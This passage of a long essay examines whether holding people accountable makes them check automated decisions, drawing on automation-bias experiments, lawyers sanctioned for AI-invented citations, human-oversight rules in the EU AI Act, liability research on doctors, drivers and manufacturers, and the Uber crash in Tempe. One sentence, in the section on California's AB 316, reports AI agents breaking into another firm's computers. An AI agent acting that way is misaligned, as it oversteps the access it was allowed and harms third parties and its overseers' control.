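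Several features of the trial add to the doubt. Each participant did one online session of about ten minutes, or roughly a minute a case, according to ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). The trial was open-label, so the doctors knew which statement about responsibility applied to them. Each of the four groups had exactly 24 people, which simple randomisation would produce only about once in a thousand trials. The platform may have recruited until each group was full, though Liu and Wu do not say so.

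The registry also dates the first enrolment to 1 December 2025, before the ethics approval on 27 December, though this may be a clerical error. Liu and Wu recorded their plan on another platform, they say before collecting data, but entered the study in the clinical registry only afterwards. The journal allowed the late registration because the risk of bias appeared low, and added a notice, reproduced with Liu and Wu's article, advising readers to assess the claims carefully.

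### Paying people to think for themselves

A person can follow a machine too often without being careless or biased. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, build on an existing model of someone who must either accept a machine's advice or work out the answer herself. She gains γ if the final answer is right and loses β if it is wrong. Working it out costs effort λ. If the machine is right with probability P_AI and she would be right with probability P_H, she does best to accept its advice whenever

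P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

Suppose she gains 1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and would give up 0.2 to avoid the work. The last term is then 0.2/2, or 0.1. If she would be right 90% of the time, she should accept advice from any machine that is right at least 80% of the time. Raising the penalty from 1 to 9 reduces the term to 0.2/10, or 0.02, so she should accept only a machine that is right at least 88% of the time. Bigger consequences narrow the gap between her accuracy and the accuracy she should require of the machine, as the deterrence view predicts, but some gap remains as long as checking takes any effort.

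Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who choose to solve a problem themselves and get it right. A bonus of λ/P_H, about 0.22 here, would cancel the incentive to defer. They tested the idea on 180 people who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images and could see an AI system's advice and its confidence. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a fixed 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus 6 pence for solving an image correctly when the system's confidence was low. Everyone could earn at most £1.80.

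The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the combined performance of people and machine. The fixed bonus led people to sacrifice accuracy for the reward. The experiment shows that consequences can change how people use a machine's advice, and that applying them equally to every case can be a mistake. But the task was short, the payments were small, and the participants could see the whole problem on their screens, which a reviewer often can't.

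The information a checker sees may matter as much as what she stands to gain. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people who fact-checked sentences written by an AI system. Google DeepMind's fact-checking assistant was better than the human raters overall, so the researchers focused on 280 sentences it was unsure about. They showed different groups of raters different parts of the assistant's work.

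When the assistant's verdict was wrong, raters who saw it together with its reasoning or its confidence did worse than unassisted raters, even though the instructions warned them in several places that the material might mislead them. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did about as well as unassisted raters when the assistant was wrong. When it was right, they were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters.

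This makes the dynamic group in the medical trial harder to interpret, since a displayed confidence level can also mislead, and it counts against relying on warnings. For the benefits office, it suggests showing the reviewer the wage records and leaving out the word "refuse". But the advantage may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate than they were on their own.

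Checking also has to be possible in the time available. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to an AI output as it became harder to verify. In Holstein's terms, λ rises, and the reviewer's own accuracy, P_H, may fall. Penalties can offset the rise in λ, but if she cannot be more accurate than the software in six minutes, deferring to it is the right choice.

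### Lawyers and invented cases

Courts provide a test outside the laboratory. Lawyers have repeatedly filed briefs citing cases that an AI system invented, even though checking whether a case exists takes minutes. A lawyer who signs a brief knows before she starts that she will answer for its contents to a judge, an opponent who wants to find mistakes, and a professional body that can end her career.

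*Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, was the first such case to become famous. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited six non-existent decisions. One of the lawyers testified that he had not realised ChatGPT could make cases up. Later penalties were often heavier. In May 2025 a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000, after he had nearly accepted their invented authorities himself. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment deterred people, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite.

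The growing count of failures gives little support to her inference about deterrence without the number of opportunities to fail. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions worldwide by late 2025, and he said the pace had risen that year from about two a week to two or three a day. But suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 200,000 in the next, and the share with an invented case falls from 1% to 0.2%. The number of briefs with an invented case rises from 100 to 400, even though each brief is five times less likely to contain one.

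Other factors also raise the count. Judges and opposing lawyers now look for invented cases, so they find more of them. Many of the people in the database represented themselves, and no bar association can discipline them. A court may take months to rule on a brief, so a new decision can concern work done before the latest penalties. A fair test would compare error rates in similar AI-assisted briefs before and after a well-publicised sanction, or between courts that punish differently.

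The cases do show that strong accountability is not enough to make people check a machine's work, even when checking is easy. The lawyer in *Mata* faced nearly every condition that Lerner and Tetlock recommend, but he didn't think there was anything to check. A threat can make people look for an error only if they believe there might be one. Believing that there was nothing to check has become a much less plausible excuse since 2023, so later failures are probably due more to haste or the hope that nobody will notice.

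### Laws that require a human overseer

Legislators often assume that a person assigned to watch a machine will notice when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems the Act classes as high-risk, including software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

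Under the article, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

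For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka's group found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors, but that two-person crews made as many errors as individuals. Those crews worked side by side, so requiring separate checks may be an important improvement.

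Article 14 gives the overseer abilities and powers, but it does not make her answer for how she uses them or require anyone to show that she catches errors. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that a clinician can remain formally responsible while in practice deferring to the system. However, Article 14 does place its duties on the organisations that can change the conditions of her work. An agency that allowed its reviewers six minutes a file would struggle to argue that they could interpret each output properly.

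Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for such oversight and found two main faults. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They often miss a machine's errors, and when they override it they frequently make the decision worse. Second, the policies therefore falsely reassure agencies, which lets them adopt faulty systems. They also shift responsibility for failures towards frontline staff, including reviewers who could not have prevented them.

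Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before adopting one. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it. Supporters of human oversight can reply that much of the discouraging evidence comes from people with little time, little training and nothing at stake. The student experiments and the targeted bonus show that performance can improve under better conditions. But this reply supports Green's proposal, because if a reviewer's value depends on those conditions, an agency can be asked to prove that it provides them.

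### Redesigning the reviewer's job

The evidence suggests changes to the benefits office. The reviewer could read the claimant's documents and record her own conclusion before seeing the software's mark. At the start of each month, the office could tell her that a panel will pick five of her files at random and ask how she reached each decision. The panel would include people from outside her manager's team, so that she could not easily guess what they wanted to hear. It would question confirmations as closely as overrides, because otherwise agreeing with the software would remain the safe choice.

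She would also need fewer files. If she reviewed only the 16 a day for which the software's confidence was lowest, she would have half an hour for each instead of six minutes. Jain and colleagues tested a similar division of labour. Their system alone was right 87.7% of the time. Sending the least certain 15% of sentences to groups of human raters raised this to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters also saw the system's evidence.

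That arrangement depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is wrong. It may misread irregular wages as a second income with high confidence, and those claims would then never reach her. Some of her 16 files should therefore come from a random sample of all claims.

None of the experiments tested this whole package or followed accountable reviewers for months, by which time the novelty of the panel would have worn off. An agency could run its own trial by planting files with known errors and stopping any decision on them before it reached a claimant. Half of the reviewers would answer to the panel and the rest would work as before. If accountability raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, about 95 planted errors in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference, or somewhat more if reviewers differ greatly in skill. If the accountable reviewers caught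 no more errors than the others, the agency would have no reason to count their accountability as a safeguard.

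## Does liability make organisations safer, and which of them should bear it?

Even if accountability does not make the reviewer check more carefully, liability might change how her agency and the developer behave, since their executives have more time than she does to weigh the costs. Courts have decided too few cases about automated decisions for researchers to test this directly. But lawmakers have often raised or lowered the liability of doctors, drivers and manufacturers, and economists have measured the effects.

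### Patients who could not sue

American military hospitals provided something close to an experiment. Between 2003 and 2013, active-duty service members treated by military doctors on a base could not sue for malpractice. Their families and retired members, who were often treated in the same hospitals, could sue, and so could active-duty members treated at civilian hospitals under contract.

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used these differences to isolate the effect of the right to sue. Suppose active-duty patients cost 8% less to treat on a base than off it, while families, who can sue in both places, cost 3% less. The 3% reflects how military hospitals differ in general, which leaves 5 percentage points to attribute to the doctors' immunity. Frakes and Gruber also studied closures of base hospitals, which sent active-duty patients to civilian hospitals and so gave them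 the right to sue.

With both methods, spending on inpatient care was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue. They also had 22% less diagnostic testing, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary of the research. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that immunity led to more deaths or readmissions.

The threat of lawsuits therefore changed what doctors did, but apparently without making patients safer. Doctors seem to have ordered extra tests mainly to protect themselves, which critics call defensive medicine. The result is inconclusive, because service members are healthier than most patients, and a modest gain in safety is hard to detect where few people die. Military doctors also don't pay damages themselves, since claims go to the federal government. They still responded, perhaps to avoid an inquiry or a mark on their record.

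Research on other hospitals suggests the same. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies of whether doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face more liability. Some studies appear in more than one row below.

| Outcome | Studies | No association with liability | At least some evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
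| Deaths, outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety indicators | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Counting studies this way can understate an effect, because small studies may miss it. Sage and Underhill (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, raise a more specific problem with how the studies measured liability. In 21 of the 37, the measure included the number or cost of claims, or the price of insurance. Bad care leads to more claims, so hospitals that face many lawsuits may look no safer than others even if the lawsuits are making them safer.

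Changes in the law are less open to this problem. Many American states have capped the damages courts can award for pain and suffering. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, conclude from a large review that these caps generally reduce the amount of treatment without making patients worse off. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and a hospital association, whose members benefit from caps, helped fund it.

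Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared hospitals in five states that introduced caps on damages, among them Texas and Florida, with hospitals elsewhere, and found that preventable adverse events became more common after the caps. Courtemanche and Garuccio note that Zabinski and Black did not detect a change in deaths. Deaths account for 15 of the 38 null results in the review by Mello and colleagues, more than any other outcome, so researchers may often have looked for deterrence in the outcome where it is hardest to detect.

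The standard of care the law requires may affect safety more than the damages it imposes. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, found that treatment may improve when a state raises the clinical standard it holds doctors to, but found no deterioration after caps on damages. Doctors can learn what to do differently from a clearer standard, but not from a change in the average award.

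### No-fault insurance and road deaths

From 1971, some American states restricted drivers' right to sue each other by adopting no-fault insurance. Each driver's own insurer pays for injuries, whoever caused the crash, and victims can sue only if their injuries or costs exceed a threshold. If fear of lawsuits makes people drive more carefully, road deaths should rise after such a change.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) estimated that no-fault laws, which restrict lawsuits over car accidents, raised traffic deaths by about 6%, equivalent to between 2,400 and 3,200 deaths a year across the whole country. It used data from every US state from 1970 to 1998. Most states that restricted lawsuits made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier researchers could not tell the two effects apart. Cohen and Dehejia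 separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed lawsuits.

Cohen and Dehejia also found that insurance made drivers less careful. Each fall of one percentage point in the share of uninsured drivers went with about 2% more deaths. This estimate is somewhat uncertain, because compulsory insurance had no consistent direct effect on deaths. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once driving without insurance became illegal, which offset the carelessness of the newly insured. Their main estimate was also smaller and no longer statistically significant when they looked only at the four years around each change in the law, though they then had much less data.

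Researchers disagree about whether no-fault car insurance increases road deaths. In 1982 Elisabeth Landes reported that it did. Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reran her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite, and two later teams found no significant effect. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, in *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance*, allowed for the possibility that states with particular accident records were more likely to adopt no-fault, and again found more deaths. An actuarial analysis reported in Carrier Management (2018) found no significant effect on how often cars collide, though careless driving could make collisions deadlier without making them more frequent. After nearly a dozen studies, a review in Jotwell judged the evidence mixed.

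If the effect is real, it is surprising, because a driver who causes a crash may die in it and so already has a strong incentive to drive carefully, even without the threat of a lawsuit. A developer's engineers run no such risk when their software wrongly refuses a claim.

### Aircraft and other products

Manufacturers resemble developers more closely than drivers or doctors do, because one design decision affects everyone who later uses the product. There is less evidence, however, on how liability affects them. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) found little statistical support for the claim that product liability had reduced accidents. Polinsky and Shavell argued that makers of widely sold products already have to satisfy regulators and fear bad publicity, so lawsuits may add too little safety to justify their cost. *The Easy Case for Products Liability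 Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky's reply, argued that a lack of good studies does not show that liability fails. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is also much weaker where the victim is not a customer, as in the benefits office.

In 1994 the US Congress freed manufacturers of small aircraft from most liability for accidents once an aircraft was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that accidents became less likely after an aircraft passed that age. Pilots and owners took fewer risks, presumably because they could no longer expect the manufacturer to compensate them or their families.

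That result partly supports deterrence, since people took more care when they had to bear more of the loss. It also suggests that holding one party liable can make another careless, as in the models where customers stop checking a developer's output because the developer is liable. But the manufacturers had designed those aircraft at least 18 years earlier. The study therefore can't show whether liability leads companies to design safer products, which is what a legislator would most want to know about software.

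Liability can also lead to deaths by making safety more expensive. Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, found that several American reforms that reduced liability were followed by fewer deaths from non-traffic accidents. They suggest that liability raises the price of things that protect people, such as medicines and doctors' services. Liability for automated decisions could similarly lead an agency to keep officials who are slower and less accurate than a machine, because nobody sues over the officials' mistakes.

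### Why the threat is often weak

A penalty encourages care by making careless people expect to pay more than careful people. Suppose a careless doctor has a 3% chance each year of facing a claim that costs 300,000, and a careful doctor has a 2% chance. Being careful then saves a doctor 3,000 a year on average. If insurance covers 95% of every claim, and the premium depends on her specialty rather than her record, being careful saves her only 150.

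The small gap between 3% and 2% reflects errors by patients and courts. Sage and Underhill cite research showing that many victims of negligence never sue, and that some patients sue doctors who did nothing wrong. Doctors also tend to know little about their own state's law, and learn about lawsuits through rumour and anecdotes. If a legislature halves damages, doctors who haven't heard about the change won't behave differently because of it.

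Road research supports the point about insurance. *On the Road Again*, a study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found that deaths rose when states required drivers to buy more cover, and attributed the rise to weaker incentives to drive carefully. Compulsory insurance still has a purpose, because without it many victims would get no compensation.

Many people would also be careful without the threat of legal action. Most doctors care about their patients and their reputations. Sage and Underhill warn that lawsuits can weaken these motives or make doctors less open about mistakes. Like Mello and colleagues, they favour making hospitals, instead of individual doctors, primarily liable. A hospital sees many cases, can change its procedures and has better information about its risks than any one doctor.

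### What carries over to automated decisions

Courts may find it easier to judge software than surgery. An expert can run a thousand past claims through the benefits software and count how often it misreads irregular wages, but nobody can repeat an operation that way. This should widen the gap between what careful and careless developers expect to pay, but only if the court can get the records and the developer has kept the version of the software that made the decision.

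Reputation is probably a weaker substitute for liability here than in medicine, because claimants can't switch agencies the way patients can often switch doctors. Many will never learn that software was involved, so they won't sue. Regulators or tribunals would have to find the errors for them.

Defensive medicine has a counterpart in human review. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 0.5% of claims, each error costs the claimant 100,000, and a court will excuse the agency if a human approved the refusal. A reviewer who signs each file without reading it might cost 20 a file. She would catch no errors, but her signature would save the agency 500 a file in expected damages. The agency would therefore hire her to avoid liability, as doctors do when they order a useless test.

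A court could remove the incentive by demanding evidence that reviewers catch errors, which fits the finding that clinical standards affect care. Strict liability would also remove it, because the agency would pay whether or not anyone had signed, and so would employ reviewers only if they prevented enough harm to justify their wages. An argument for liability therefore doesn't necessarily support human review, and a badly designed liability rule can lead agencies to employ reviewers only to satisfy a court.

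### The person in the driver's seat

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach to the signature. While an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat (the "user-in-charge") cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. If the vehicle signals for the user to take over, they become responsible for the driving again once they have had enough time to do so.

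A company must be responsible for each authorised vehicle and keep it driving safely and legally. The government must set a safety standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a fault, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as in aviation.

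Compensation is handled separately. Under an Act of 2018, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the company if the company's system was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The government has aimed to bring the whole framework into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether it makes vehicles safer. But it fits the evidence on automation bias well, because it doesn't rely on a passenger to notice a rare error.

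### Benavides v. Tesla

The Act would not have protected George McGee, who was supposed to supervise his car's driver-assistance system. In April 2019 he was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

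In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and exaggerated what the system could do. Tesla blamed McGee alone and said no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

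The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

Dividing the damages also reduces each party's incentive to prevent harm. Suppose Tesla could have prevented this crash by restricting Autopilot to suitable roads, at a cost of $60 million. That would have been worth doing, since the crash caused $129 million of harm. But a company that expected to pay only a third of the damages would have saved just $42.6 million, less than the precaution cost, and so would not have taken it. With the punitive damages, it would have saved about $243 million, enough to justify the precaution. Punitive damages can also make up for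 the cases that never reach a court, though a jury choosing a round number is unlikely to get either adjustment right.

The trial also showed why access to records matters. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered data about the crash that Tesla had said it could not find. Without such data, a jury may have little evidence except that the driver was looking for his phone.

### Europe's new product liability rules

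The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which had long been disputed. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were not careless. They can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale, for example through an update or through learning that remains under their control.

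Victims still have to show that the product was defective and caused their harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer owes no less when somebody else, such as the deployer, also contributed to the harm.

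Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country is late, people harmed there can't normally rely on the directive against a private company, so they would remain under the older national rules. The rules may also continue to differ between countries. Manufacturers can generally escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but the directive lets countries restrict this defence.

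The claimant in the benefits office would probably gain nothing from the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. It does not cover a wrongful refusal of money unless the refusal makes her ill. The directive therefore gives the developer of a surgical robot a strong reason to test it, but gives much less reason to a developer whose software decides who gets housing support, credit or a job.

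A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped her by easing the burden of proof in claims based on fault. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer (2025), in *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, criticises the draft for apparently excluding harm caused when a person acts on a machine's advice. The drafters reasoned that victims could trace such harm to a human act.

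Mayrhofer replies that the human's influence may be illusory, and that the claimant's main difficulty is proving a breach of duty rather than tracing the act. The claimant knows who signed her refusal, but she can't show that anyone broke a duty without knowing how the software works, how the reviewer used it or how the agency organised the checks. The exclusion could also have encouraged agencies to add a token reviewer, though Mayrhofer thinks the wording of the main articles left room for some claims against the organisation.

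### Barring an excuse and naming a manager

California made a narrower change. Under its law AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the system caused it autonomously. If a company's AI agents broke into another firm's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the company could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that nobody told the agents to do it.

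The law closes one version of the responsibility gap, but it does not create strict liability. A plaintiff must still prove her case under ordinary law, which often means proving carelessness. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. The law covers both developers and deployers, so it leaves open how they should share the loss.

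Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, holds individuals inside the firm liable. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the firm breaks a regulatory rule in one of those areas, regulators can penalise the manager personally, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers therefore know beforehand that they will have to answer for their areas, even though they won't see individual decisions.

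The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how this can apply to technology. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the main supplier was ready. In their view, he still had a duty to question the system even though it came from a specialist.

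The rules also bar a financial firm from paying a regulator's fine for its manager or insuring him against it, which limits how far insurance can weaken the deterrent. Still, the fine came five years after the failure, and regulators have brought few such cases. A manager may also respond by collecting paperwork to prove he took reasonable steps, which is another form of defensive practice.

The four laws place the incentive on different people:

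| Law | Who gets a reason to take care | What brings consequences | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Vehicles Act (UK) | The company behind the self-driving system | Unsafe driving, or false safety information | Covers only authorised vehicles |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | The manufacturer, including a software developer | A defect that causes injury or certain other damage | Leaves out purely financial loss |
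| AB 316 (California) | Developers, deployers and anyone who modifies the system | Liability under existing law, without the autonomy defence | Victims may still have to prove carelessness |
| Senior Managers Regime (UK) | A named executive, usually at the deployer | A breach in the executive's area that reasonable steps might have prevented | Covers only finance, and regulators seldom use it |

None of them requires a human to approve each output. The person held accountable is usually someone who could have changed the system, the conditions of its use or the decision to use it.

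### The case for charging the deployer

Mayrhofer argues for looking beyond the employee who worked with the machine to the organisation that employs her. The organisation is usually easier for victims to identify and has more money. It can also change the conditions in which its staff make mistakes. Under German law, it must take the precautions that are possible and reasonable, and Mayrhofer uses psychological research to work out what those are.

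In one experiment she describes, doctors reading scans were right about 77% of the time without a machine's advice, but only about 55% of the time when a machine gave them wrong advice. In another, people matched lines of equal length, a task so easy that 98% of unaided answers were correct. They still followed a machine's obviously wrong advice about 27% of the time. They followed it less often when a second machine gave the correct answer, or when they believed the task was important.

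An organisation can act on such findings by having staff record their own view first, providing a second system, training people to question both themselves and the software, and explaining what is at stake. In Mayrhofer's analysis, whether a court should require these measures depends on the Hand formula. A wealthy company can bear more of a burden than a small one, and a mistranslated medicine label does more harm than a mistranslated Christmas card. A human check prevents more errors if the person and the machine judge in different ways, but adds little if both misread irregular wages for the same reason.

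Under her approach, judges would have to follow a changing field of research and decide which findings apply. Training can also make staff more familiar with a reliable system and so less watchful. The claimant would often need evidence from inside the agency to show that it had neglected a reasonable measure. A strictly liable agency would have to work out which measures were worth their cost, and it is better placed than a court to test them.

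### The case for charging the developer

Mayrhofer compares the organisation only with its employee, not with the company that built the system. The case for making the developer liable too is strong, because it can remove a fault once for everybody. Suppose ten agencies use the same software, its error with irregular wages causes 2 million of harm a year at each, and the developer could fix it for 5 million. If only the agencies are liable, none of them would pay for the fix alone, although together they lose 20 million a year. Each may not know that the others have the same problem. If the developer were liable, it would fix the error at once, because the fix costs less than a year of the harm.

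Small deployers also find it hard to judge what they are buying. A council with one data analyst can't test a model that took a large company months to build. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, when buyers can't see how accurate a system is, developer liability works better once systems are fairly accurate. A contract could pass the deployer's losses back to the developer, but software suppliers commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. An agency that pays 300,000 a year could then recover only about 300,000 of its 2 million loss.

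But the developer doesn't set the quota of eighty files. It can't stop an agency from using the software on a type of claim nobody tested it on, or from ignoring two hundred tribunal rulings. A developer that had to pay for all of this would raise its prices for careful and careless agencies alike, unless it could monitor how each used the system.

The better rule is therefore to let the claimant recover her whole loss from either organisation and have the two divide it afterwards. She would not need to know whether a bad model or a bad procedure caused the refusal, and she would still be paid if one of them were bankrupt. The division should depend on which organisation could have prevented the error more cheaply. The agency would bear most of the loss if the developer had warned it about irregular wages and it still allowed six minutes a file. The developer should bear the loss if it had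 known of the fault and kept quiet, even though an agency employee signed the letter.

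## Does blame reach the people who had control?

A court can divide a loss according to who could have prevented it only if it can find out who that was. The blame role and the incentive role both depend on the answer. Disciplining the reviewer for a refusal she could not have caught serves neither role, and it teaches the manager who set her quota that someone else will take the blame for his choices.

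### Four barriers to accountability

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum argued that computers were making it harder to establish who should answer for a harm. On the account of blame she used, a person is to blame if he helped to cause the harm and was at fault in doing so. She described four barriers to showing this:

- Many hands: this is the problem Bovens described, and in computing those closest to the harm are often not those who made the important decisions.
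- Bugs: developers describe errors as an inevitable feature of software, so nobody asks whether a particular error was careless.
- The computer as scapegoat: once people have blamed the machine, they tend to stop looking for the humans behind it.
- Ownership without liability: software companies claim strong property rights over their products, but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage.

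*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, applies these barriers to machine learning. They found that more people contribute to a system than in 1996. One team defines the task and picks the data, another trains many versions of a model and selects the best, and a third monitors it in use. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model that another company has trained. If such a model misreads irregular wages, its maker can say that nobody mentioned housing claims, and the developer can say that it relied on a widely used component. Cooper and colleagues think engineers could trace such harms, but a claimant could hardly do so alone.

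Bugs are also a better excuse than they used to be, because every statistical model makes some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine software that detects tumours with 94% accuracy. If it misses a tumour, the developer can say it is performing as promised. If it does worse than 94%, the developer can call the shortfall a bug. Both excuses hide the fact that somebody decided 94% was good enough, and Cooper and colleagues point out that a developer can switch between them as each one fails.

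Under "ownership without liability", they describe companies that cite trade secrets to keep auditors out, and companies that blame the user. Their example of blaming the user is Tesla's response to accidents involving Autopilot, in which the scapegoat is a person rather than the computer.

The barriers can change. Many researchers treated discrimination by algorithms as a fault and looked for ways to correct it, though they could have dismissed it as unavoidable error. Cooper and colleagues take this as evidence that what counts as inevitable depends partly on what people demand. They recommend audits at each stage of development, and strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm.

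### The moral crumple zone

Nissenbaum's barriers can keep blame from reaching the people who built a system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame can fall instead on the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the failure. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

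One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on other readings, inferred that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the accident, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

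In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. His colleague could not feel what he was doing, because the two control sticks did not move together. The wings' angle to the airflow became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the correct response, the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, though Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

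The operators made serious mistakes in both cases, and Elish does not claim otherwise; her concept is about disproportionate blame. Her evidence is limited to a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly.

Elish gives one counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to its manufacturer. The technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was patients' complaints of pain. The accidents also became public only almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the software. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

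### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and camera footage.

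| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
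| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also deliberately included the one-second delay, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, and it relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

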